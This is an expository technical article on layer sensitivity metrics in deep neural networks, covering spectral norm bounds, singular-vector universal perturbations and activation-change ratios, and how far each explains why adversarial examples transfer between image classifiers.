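# Layer sensitivity metrics in deep neural networks and what they explain about adversarial transfer

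## Adversarial examples, transfer and three meanings of layer sensitivity

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a class label, through a chain of numerical steps called layers. Small, deliberate changes to the input can make a network give the wrong label, and an input altered to fool one network often fools others. Layer sensitivity metrics measure, layer by layer, how strongly a network reacts to such changes. Engineers use them to choose which layers to protect or to store at lower precision. Some researchers have also used them for the far more ambitious purpose of explaining why separate networks share the same errors. No single metric has become standard, and the word "sensitivity" covers several quantities that can give conflicting results for the same layer.

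### Layers, activations and norms

A network with $K$ layers is a composition of functions:

$$f(x) = f_K(f_{K-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x)) \dots))$$

Here $x$ is the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and each $f_k$ is one layer. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights set in training, adds a constant to each result and applies a nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The activations $a_k(x)$ are the numbers that layer $k$ outputs for input $x$. The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

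A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm, $\|v\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so small changes to many entries add up. The max norm, $\|v\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute value of any entry. Under a max-norm limit of 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel value in an ordinary digital image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers fail. Later work mostly replaces "too small to notice" with a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, so an adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies, with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks,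 points out that most evaluations assume the original inputs were correctly labelled and the perturbation does not change what the image shows. Both assumptions make it harder to count how often adversarial examples transfer.

### One-step and repeated gradient attacks

An attacker who knows the network's weights can find a harmful perturbation using the loss, $L(x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input $x$ to raise it. The loss gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, gives the direction in which to change the input. It contains one derivative per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises.

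Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The sign function keeps only a plus or a minus for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other perturbation within the max-norm budget could increase it more. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

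Such large effects are possible because small changes to many inputs add up. Suppose a unit sums $n$ inputs with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if $\epsilon$ is fixed. If all the weights have magnitude $m$ and each input instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the changes mostly cancel, so the expected shift is zero and the typical shift is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the aligned perturbation shifts the sum nearly 400 times as far as typical random noise with the same max norm.

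Real losses are curved, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the result to the nearest point within the budget around the original input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. The paper took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This conjecture is based on experiments on two sets of small images, though PGD has remained a basic tool since. It also applies only to the network being attacked directly,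 and an attack that works better on that network can transfer less well to others.

### Transfer and how to count it

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model, the source, to fool another model, the target. Szegedy and colleagues first reported it in neural networks. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained small networks on each half, so two networks of the same design had no training images in common. They then altered test images just enough to fool one network every time and passed those images to the other.

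The network trained on the other half of the data misclassified only 5.9% of the altered images, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations by roughly two thirds in the same direction, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the enlarged size still caused only 2.7%. A third network, trained on the same half as the source network but with a different number of units, misclassified 26.2% of the images with the original perturbations and 98% of those with the enlarged ones. These networks were tiny by modern standards, but the comparison with noise leaves little doubt that the direction of the change carried over between models.

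Another of their figures shows how easily a transfer count can mislead. Perturbations made for one linear classifier gave a 22.7% error rate on a second linear classifier, which heavy regularisation (a penalty on large weights) had made rather poor. Almost none of that error came from transfer, because the second classifier already had a 21.2% error rate on the unaltered training images, and strong random noise also produced a 22.7% error rate.

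The remedy is to count only the cases in which transfer could have happened. For a source model $F$, a target model $G$ and a perturbation $\delta_F$ computed on $F$, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

$$T(F \to G) = P\left[\,G(x+\delta_F) \ne y \;\middle|\; F(x) = G(x) = y \text{ and } F(x+\delta_F) \ne y\,\right]$$

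The transfer rate must be measured only on inputs that both models label correctly when clean and for which the attack succeeds on the source. If the target was already wrong, the perturbation did not cause the error. If the source was already wrong, the attack had no correct label to change, and an input that both models mislabel may simply be a hard image. Requiring success on the source keeps the strength of the attack from affecting the rate. Without these conditions, the transfer rate might rise only because one of the models had become less accurate.

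*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) shows how much this matters by reporting two counts for the same attacks. The source and target were two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. The filtered count included only images that the source classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. The raw count was the target's error rate on all 1,000 attacked images.

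- For a repeated attack that pushes each image towards the class the source finds least likely, the filtered rate was 13% and the raw rate 32%. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images anyway, which is roughly the size of the gap.
- For FGSM the discrepancy ran the other way, 56% filtered against 52% raw, because FGSM left about a third of the images correctly classified even by the source, and the raw count includes those failures.
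- For a repeated version of FGSM, close to PGD, the figures were 46% filtered and 51% raw.

One-step and multi-step attacks appear to transfer equally well when measured by raw error, but the one-step attack leads by ten points on the filtered count. Kurakin and colleagues' filter left in images that the target misclassified even before the attack, so their 13% is, if anything, too high.

Papers still calculate attack success differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the "fooling rate" as the share of examples fooling the source model that also fool the target, but its glossary describes it as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Papers on universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many inputs, generally use the same term for the share of inputs whose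 predicted class changes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, averages success over the whole set of adversarial examples.

The size of the perturbation budget can also distort transfer results. That benchmark uses the customary 16/255, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a change this large can degrade the image enough to lower accuracy on many models, even if they share no particular weakness. They prefer 4/255 and test only on images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly when clean. Both choices lower the reported transfer rates but make the remaining transfer better evidence of a shared weakness.

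Transfer between an arbitrary pair of models can be quite weak. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 60 detectors of manipulated face images against one another, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs. They counted success only on fakes that the target had caught before the attack. The average success rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and 19.52% for an attack they optimised to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. When an attacker could pick the best result for each image from many source models, the average rose to 64.48%, even after the researchers excluded sources that shared the target's architecture or its full set of training fakes. An explanation of transfer therefore also has to account for the failures, and for why one source works where another does not.

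### Three quantities under one name

A perturbation enters at the input, passes through the layers and may change the prediction. Researchers have measured "the sensitivity of a layer" at different points along this path.

One option is to measure how much the layer alone amplifies a change, which is the size of the change leaving the layer divided by the size of the change entering it. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W_k$, the greatest possible amplification is the largest singular value of $W_k$, also known as its operator norm or spectral norm. *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices* (2025) uses this norm as each layer's capacity to amplify noise. Szegedy and colleagues computed such norms for an image classifier in the same paper that reported transfer, but wrote that the results "don't attempt to explain why these examples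 generalize" across models.

A different quantity starts at the input and stops at the layer. It compares the activations for the clean and the altered input:

$$\frac{\|a_k(x+\delta) - a_k(x)\|_2}{\|a_k(x)\|_2}$$

*QUANOS* (Panda, 2020), which presents a method for storing layers at different numerical precision, calls this ratio adversarial noise sensitivity and describes it as the sensitivity of each layer's computation. That slightly overstates what the ratio measures, because the value for layer 10 reflects the combined effect of layers 1 to 10. If layer 10 just copied its input, it would receive the same score as layer 9. A high value shows that the disturbance is large at that layer, but not that the layer created it.

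The remaining quantity is how far the network's final output moves when something changes at layer $k$, whatever the cause. *SAfER* (2023) defines a layer's importance this way, by disturbing its weights or activations and measuring the effect on the function the whole network computes. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) gives an upper bound on this effect. A change of size $\epsilon$ at layer $l$ moves the output by at most $K_l \epsilon$, where $K_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of all the layers after layer $l$, meaning the greatest factor by which they can stretch any difference. The paper then argues that early layers matter more, because a change there passes through more layers.

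That last step is weak because an extra layer raises the bound only if it can stretch differences, and even then the bound only limits how large the difference can be. *AG-REPA* (2026) writes the same path as a product of Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that describe how each layer's output responds to small changes around a given input. It notes that the product "may amplify, preserve, or attenuate" a perturbation, and offers the greater leverage of early layers as a motivation rather than a proof, which is the safer reading.

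For any one perturbation, the three quantities are related by multiplication. The amplification from the input to the output is the amplification from the input to layer $k$ times the amplification from layer $k$ to the output, and each of these factors is the product of the amplifications by the single layers it spans. Problems arise when a paper measures one factor and draws conclusions about another. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, calls a layer vulnerable if small input perturbations shift its activations disproportionately, but justifies this score by the spectral norms of single layers. A layer with a small norm can be scored as vulnerable only because the layers before it amplify the perturbation a lot.

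Each quantity also has a worst-case form, which is the largest amplification over all directions, and an average-case form, which describes a typical random direction. For a matrix with $n$ inputs and singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, the root-mean-square amplification is $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots)/n}$. If a matrix has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 others equal to 1, its worst-case amplification is 10 and its average is about 1.05. Testing this layer with random noise will therefore show nothing unusual, even though an attacker who finds the most amplified direction gets a tenfold effect.

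*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates the local Lipschitz constants of a vision model's layers from random noise of up to 8/255 and averages the results. A Lipschitz constant is a worst case, so random samples can only give a lower bound on it. Such estimates are useful for comparing layers under noise but less informative about attacks. Panda's ratio falls between the random-noise and worst-case measures because it follows the one direction found by a specific attack.

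### A two-layer example

A two-layer linear network, small enough to check by hand, shows how far these measures can diverge. Its first layer is the matrix diag(3, 0.5), which multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 0.5. Its second layer is the row (0.1, 2), which sums the two activations with weights 0.1 and 2. For the input (1, 1), the activations of layer 1 are (3, 0.5), with a Euclidean norm of about 3.04, and the output is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. The table follows two perturbations of equal size through the network.

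| | Perturbation (0.1, 0) | Perturbation (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in layer 1's activations | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.05) |
| The same, relative to their norm | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amplification from the input to layer 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Amplification from layer 1 to the output | 0.1 | 2 |
| Change in the output | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| The same, relative to the output | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The perturbation that changes layer 1's activations more has the smaller effect on the output. Layer 1 triples its size, but layer 2 then removes nearly all of it. Layer 1 halves the other perturbation, which still moves the output more than three times as far. A search for dangerous inputs based on layer 1's activations would therefore pick the wrong perturbation.

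Real networks can show the same kind of disagreement. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with typing errors and similar corruptions. At every layer they measured how far the internal state had drifted from its clean version, and how often restoring the clean state at that layer rescued the answer. In the two models where restoration worked reliably enough for their test, layers that had drifted more tended to rescue the answer less often, with rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. The evidence is thin because neighbouring layers are so similar that each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent points, and typing errors are not attacks. At least in Llama-3, part of the negative correlation may also come from depth, since drift builds up through the layers while a clean state restored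 early can benefit every later layer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the most disturbed layers have the most influence on the answer.

To examine transfer, consider a second toy network with the same layer 1 but with the two weights of layer 2 swapped, from (0.1, 2) to (2, 0.1). Every layer-1 figure in the table stays the same, and so does the largest singular value of each layer. But the output for the input (1, 1) is now 6.05. The perturbation (0, 0.1), which was the more harmful one in the first network, changes this output by less than 0.1%, while (0.1, 0) changes it by 9.9%. The two networks therefore have the same layer norms and the same disturbance at layer 1, but are most sensitive to perturbations in different directions. This raises the question of whether a per-layer statistic can explain an error that two models share.

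## Measuring worst-case amplification

Researchers measure worst-case amplification mainly in two ways. Norms computed from each layer's weights give a guarantee that holds for every input but is usually too weak to use. The Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer gives an actual perturbation, which researchers can try on other networks.

### The product bound

In symbols, the operator norm of a weight matrix $W$ is

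$$\|W\| = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\|Wv\|_2}{\|v\|_2}$$

Szegedy and colleagues used it to limit how far a whole network can amplify a perturbation. Take a layer that computes $\max(0, W_k a + b_k)$, where $a$ is the incoming list of activations, and let $r$ be the change in $a$. The constant $b_k$ cancels when one subtracts the clean output from the altered one. Replacing negative numbers with zero, a step called ReLU, never moves two numbers farther apart. So

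$$\|f_k(a + r) - f_k(a)\|_2 \le \|W_k r\|_2 \le \|W_k\|\,\|r\|_2$$

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, cannot increase the distance either, provided the patches do not overlap. The change leaving layer 1 is the change entering layer 2, and so on, which gives the product bound:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|\right)\|\delta\|_2$$

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and the full matrix that represents this operation is enormous. Szegedy and colleagues avoided building that matrix by taking the Fourier transform of the filters, which splits the layer into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these small matrices, so the directions that a convolution amplifies most are wave patterns.

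Szegedy and colleagues calculated the norm of each layer in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The norms were, in order, 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. They concluded that instability can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. The product of the eight norms, ignoring the pooling and normalisation steps, gives an upper limit on amplification of about 793,000. A product this large does not prove that a harmful perturbation exists, although a small one would prove that no small perturbation can change the output much.

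*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still gives the product of spectral norms as the basic upper bound for feedforward networks.

### How loose the bound is

In the two-layer example from the previous section, layer 1 has norm 3 and layer 2 has norm $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.0$, so the bound on amplification is about 6.0. Multiplying the two matrices first gives the row (0.3, 1), whose norm is about 1.04. The bound is nearly six times too high because layer 1 mostly stretches the first coordinate, which has a weight of only 0.1 in layer 2.

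Swapping the weights of layer 2 changes the combined row to (6, 0.05) and the true amplification to 6.0, so the same bound is almost exact. The two networks have identical layer norms, but the worst perturbation grows sixfold in one and barely grows in the other. The product of the layer norms is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

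Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the gap between the product of the layer norms and the actual amplification in the convolutional layers of a pretrained AlexNet. Their norms for the five layers multiply to 2,510. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they deleted the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belonged to inactive units, multiplied the remaining matrices and computed the largest singular value of the product. The highest value for any photograph was 1.44. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the distance between the outputs was at most 0.0073 times the distance between the inputs.

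The 2,510 is an upper bound on amplification for all inputs. A very small perturbation of a real photograph can reach an amplification of 1.44, while the 0.0073 applies to photographs that lie far apart in no particular direction. The true worst case is therefore between 1.44 and 2,510. Zou and colleagues thought it was close to 1.44, partly because images of pure noise gave lower values than photographs did.

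They offered two reasons for the gap. One is the misalignment in the toy example, where a layer never receives the direction it would stretch most, and the other is that ReLU and max pooling tend to shrink distances. When they removed the ReLU steps and repeated the comparison of random pairs, the largest ratio rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet, a deeper network.

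A network is easy to fool even when its amplification is near 1. Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images along its own top singular vector, and AlexNet's label changed after a step with a Euclidean norm on the order of 1,000. A norm of 1,000 spread over about 155,000 pixel values typically changes each value by only 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Bounds on worst-case amplification can be extremely loose for transformers. Standard self-attention has no finite worst-case amplification over all inputs, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, had to modify it and constrain the weights before they could compute a bound. Their 145-million-parameter model matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline on internet text only when they let the bound grow to $10^{264}$. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared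 with 148,480 in the baseline. When they held the bound below 10, accuracy fell to 21.2%.

The bound becomes informative when training keeps it small. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but their bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. The researchers also trained the two networks differently, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the bound.

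### Finding the worst direction for a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, avoided multiplying norms by treating all the layers up to a chosen one as a single function. The Jacobian of hidden layer $k$ is $J_k(x) = \partial a_k / \partial x$, and for a small perturbation

$$a_k(x + \delta) - a_k(x) \approx J_k(x)\,\delta$$

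Any misalignment between layers 1 to $k$ is already inside this matrix. The worst perturbation for the layer is then the solution of

$$\max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J_k(x)\,v\|_q$$

Here the $p$-norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root. The Euclidean norm is the case $p = 2$, and the max norm is the limit as $p$ goes to infinity. The solution $v$ is the $(p,q)$-singular vector and the maximum is the $(p,q)$-singular value. With $p = q = 2$ they are the ordinary top singular vector and value. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose $p = \infty$ because attackers are usually limited in how much they can change each pixel. They chose $q = 10$, which gives most weight to the most disturbed activations but is easier to optimise than the max norm.

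They solved the problem with a generalised power method. Let $\psi_r(z) = \text{sign}(z)\,|z|^{r-1}$, applied to each entry of a list. Starting from some initial $v$, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute $u = J_k v$, the predicted change in every activation.
2. Replace $u$ with $\psi_q(u)$. For $q = 10$ this raises the size of each entry to the ninth power and keeps its sign, so the largest changes dominate.
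3. Multiply by the transpose, $J_k^{\top}\psi_q(u)$. The result has one number per pixel value, which is positive if raising that value would increase the disturbance.
4. Apply $\psi_{p'}$, where $1/p + 1/p' = 1$. For $p = \infty$, $p'$ is 1 and $\psi_1$ keeps only the sign, so every entry becomes plus or minus 1.
5. Rescale $v$ to a $p$-norm of 1, compute $\|J_k v\|_q$, and stop once this value settles.

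The fast gradient sign method is a special case. If the "layer" is the loss itself and there is only one image, a single pass gives the sign of the loss gradient, possibly with every sign flipped.

For a universal perturbation, Khrulkov and Oseledets stacked the Jacobians of 64 images on top of each other and ran the same algorithm on the tall matrix, which maximises the total disturbance:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} \|J_k(x_j)\,v\|_q^q$$

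Storing this matrix for an early layer of VGG-19, one of the networks they attacked, would take about 30 terabytes. The algorithm needs only products of the matrix with a vector, which standard deep learning software can compute without building the matrix. The iteration is not guaranteed to find the best possible $v$, so the singular values it returns are lower bounds on the worst case of the linear model.

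### Singular values and fooling rates by layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets scaled each singular vector to a max norm of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, added it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted how many predictions changed. They attacked VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are closely related convolutional networks, and ResNet50, which is deeper and has a different design.

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
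|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | block2_pool | 1165.74 | 0.52 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv1 | 2200.08 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv2 | 3146.66 | 0.50 |
| VGG-16 | block3_conv3 | 6282.64 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | block2_pool | 784.82 | 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv1 | 1274.99 | 0.33 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv2 | 1600.77 | 0.50 |
| VGG-19 | block3_conv3 | 3063.72 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | conv1 | 59.69 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19.21 | 0.35 |
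| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 15.55 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 138.81 | 0.34 |

The attack reached a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19 using 16 images, whereas an earlier method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed roughly 3,000 images to reach similar rates.

The singular value was a poor measure of which layer matters. In VGG-19, block3_conv3 has almost four times the singular value of block2_pool but a lower fooling rate. In ResNet50, the layer with by far the largest singular value is tied for the lowest fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets acknowledged this and noted that layers nearer the input seemed to give better perturbations.

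They still saw a rough match between singular values and fooling rates when comparing whole networks. In their plots of all layers, VGG-19 generally had larger singular values than VGG-16, and VGG-16 larger than ResNet50, which is also the order of the best fooling rates. This correlation covers only three networks, and the table does not fully support it, since VGG-16 has the larger value at all four layers that the two VGG networks share.

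A more basic reason not to compare these values across layers is that they depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. The singular value at that layer rises tenfold, while the singular vector and its fooling rate stay the same. One advantage of relative activation change is that it avoids this problem by dividing the change by the size of the clean activations.

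Even with the scale fixed, a hidden layer's Jacobian leaves out the effect of later layers. A perturbation that changes the hidden layer more than another may therefore change the output less, as in the first two-layer network.

### Perturbations too large for the linear approximation

The singular vector is the worst direction only while the Jacobian predicts the response correctly. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how large a perturbation can get before that prediction fails. They used seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They enlarged perturbations step by step and recorded when the embedding's movement differed from the prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. They measured perturbations in grey levels, each a typical change of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

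Along random directions, the median image left the linear range at a perturbation size between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. Along the top singular direction, it left at smaller sizes, and in four encoders the median was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest size tested. At about one grey level along the top singular direction, the median squared movement was at most 3.2% of the Jacobian's prediction, so the distance moved was less than a fifth of the predicted distance.

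Khrulkov and Oseledets moved every pixel value by 10 grey levels. Their case differs somewhat because they attacked hidden layers near the input with one vector fitted to 64 images, and those layers may stay linear under larger perturbations than a final embedding does. But 10 grey levels is so far past the measured range that the singular value should not be treated as a measure of the damage. The singular vector is better understood as a good guess at a harmful direction, which can then be checked against the fooling rates.

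### Transfer of the singular vectors

Khrulkov and Oseledets took the best perturbation from each network and tested it on the other two. Each row of the table below gives the fooling rates for one source model.

| Source model | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

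The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own perturbations did. This result would be hard to explain if each network had a different weak direction.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that the perturbations transfer because image networks of any design learn to detect edges in their early layers, so a perturbation full of false edges disrupts all of them. The perturbations did resemble images that other researchers had made to activate an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet, and the VGG-19 perturbation, the most effective one, had a clear edge-like pattern.

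The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A direct test would add edge patterns of the same size that did not come from any Jacobian. If these fooled the networks just as often, the effect would not depend on the singular vectors. Another test would check whether perturbations from early layers transfer better than those from late layers, but the transfer table includes only one perturbation per network. The fooling rates also count every changed prediction, including those on images the network had already misclassified.

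*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) repeated the transfer test on nine newer networks, including two vision transformers, and added a sparse version of the attack. The sparse version uses the same power method, but after multiplying by the transpose it keeps only the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a large $k$ and gradually lowers it until the perturbation changes 5% of the pixels. Each perturbation was computed from 256 images. Layers near the input again worked best.

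The sparse perturbations had a fooling rate of 94.8% on ResNet152, compared with 35.9% for the dense original. On the vision transformer ViT, the rates were 52.5% and 26.0%. The comparison is uneven because the dense perturbation could change each pixel value by only 10/255 of the full range, while the sparse one could change its chosen pixels by the whole range. The sparse perturbation's Euclidean size could therefore be up to 5.7 times as large.

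Sparse perturbations also transferred better than dense ones. Averaged over the 72 ordered pairs of different networks, the fooling rate was about 54% for sparse perturbations and 22% for dense ones. The dense average is well below the rates of 38% to 60% in the 2017 table, and two unusual pairs raise it. Dense perturbations from DenseNet161 and ResNet152 fooled InceptionV3 on about 90% and 88% of images, although InceptionV3's own dense perturbation fooled it on only 28%. Without those two pairs, the average is just under 20%.

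The sparse transfer rates depend much more on the target than on the source. ResNet101 changed its prediction on 76% to 98% of images whichever network the perturbation came from, and EfficientNetB3 on only 9% to 15%. If transfer came from a sensitive direction that source and target share, a perturbation should work best on the network it was computed on, but the one computed on EfficientNetB3 fooled that network on 15% of images and ResNet101 on 77%. These numbers better fit a simpler explanation, that ResNets are easily fooled by bright speckles in almost any arrangement. Testing random speckles of the same size and number would distinguish between the two explanations, but the transfer tables have no such control.

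### Why random noise understates the worst case

Many sensitivity scores avoid searching for the worst direction and average over all directions instead. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from the input to the class probabilities, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If random noise $\delta$ adds an independent change of variance $s^2$ to each input value, the cross terms average to zero and

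$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = s^2 \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2 = s^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

Across thousands of fully connected networks, those with a lower average norm tended to be more accurate on new images. Novak and colleagues contrasted this average-case sensitivity with the "highly specific perturbations" studied in adversarial research, and did not present the norm as a measure of adversarial weakness.

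The difference is large for images because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction. In $d$ dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along the top singular vector, which is 1/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Drawing more samples hardly helps, because even the best of 10,000 random directions would typically have a component of about 4/388 and so pick up roughly 1% of the top singular value. Based on the Jacobians of the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, the top singular direction should move the embedding about 130 to 220 times as far as a random direction does.

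Those are linear predictions, and the top direction's advantage over random directions is smaller for perturbations of realistic size. At around one grey level, the response along the top direction has flattened, while random directions move the embedding farther than predicted. Combining the medians for the two gives a remaining advantage below about 40-fold, which is still a large error for a score meant to capture the worst case.

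The Frobenius norm can also mislead when researchers compare a defended network with an undefended one. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured ResNet-50 models after adversarial training with larger and larger budgets. The average squared amplification that the Jacobian predicts fell by a factor of about 1,700. But the prediction still held only for perturbations up to about 0.2 grey levels, and beyond that the squared response to random noise peaked at up to 658 times the prediction. Using the Jacobian alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the training reduced sensitivity at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

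Sampled estimates are more useful alongside upper bounds. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) plots the highest amplification among 10,000 random perturbations of one input as a "naive lower bound", below upper bounds derived from the weights. The true value must lie between the two. For large perturbations, the upper bounds approach the layer's spectral norm.

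*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* gives a useful theory of why differential attention layers should be sensitive, though it offers no such upper bound on the values it samples. An attention layer computes a map of weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to every other part. Differential attention computes two maps and subtracts them, $A_1 - \lambda A_2$, to cancel noise that they share. The subtraction also cancels some of the effect of a perturbation that pushes both maps the same way, but if the perturbation pushes them in opposite ways, the effects add up. The combined gradient can then be up to $1 + \lambda\rho$ times that of $A_1$ alone, where $\rho$ is the size of the second map's gradient divided by the first's.

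The sampled estimates agreed with this theory. They were higher for layers with differential attention than for ordinary attention layers, both in small vision transformers and in CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images to text. Within a network, they were often lower in later layers than in earlier ones. Real attacks are better evidence than these estimates because they search for harmful directions. In single-layer models on CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 1/255 succeeded more often against differential attention than against standard attention. The success rate also depended on the starting value of $\lambda$, rising from 41% at 0.5 to 85% at 0.8, then falling to 42% at 0.95.

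The average estimate per layer rose with depth, yet attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often against the deeper models. At 4/255 they succeeded against nearly all of them. The paper attributes the mismatch to later layers cancelling part of what earlier layers amplify. This could well be right, since high amplification by single layers raises the upper bound for the whole network but not necessarily its actual amplification. The sampling may also have distorted the trend in the estimates, because random noise may underestimate the worst case by different factors at different depths.

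## Measuring the relative change in a layer's activations

A cheaper way to measure sensitivity is to run one attack and record how far it moves each layer's activations. This takes two passes through the network per image, one with the clean input and one with the altered input. The relative activation change from the first section, written for any $p$-norm, is

$$r_k = \frac{\|a_k(x+\delta) - a_k(x)\|_p}{\|a_k(x)\|_p}$$

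A value of 0.1 means the change is a tenth as large as the clean activations. If the clean and altered activations have the same Euclidean norm, a value of 1 means they point 60 degrees apart.

With $p = 2$, this is Panda's adversarial noise sensitivity (ANS). *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) defines the same ratio for any $p$ and calls it the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), but its curves use $p = 2$ and so show ANS. Panda presented ANS as a new metric, but *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) had already used the identical ratio under the name "normalized distance". The idea goes back to earlier work on random noise and on cleaning attacked images.

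### Random noise fades while attacks grow

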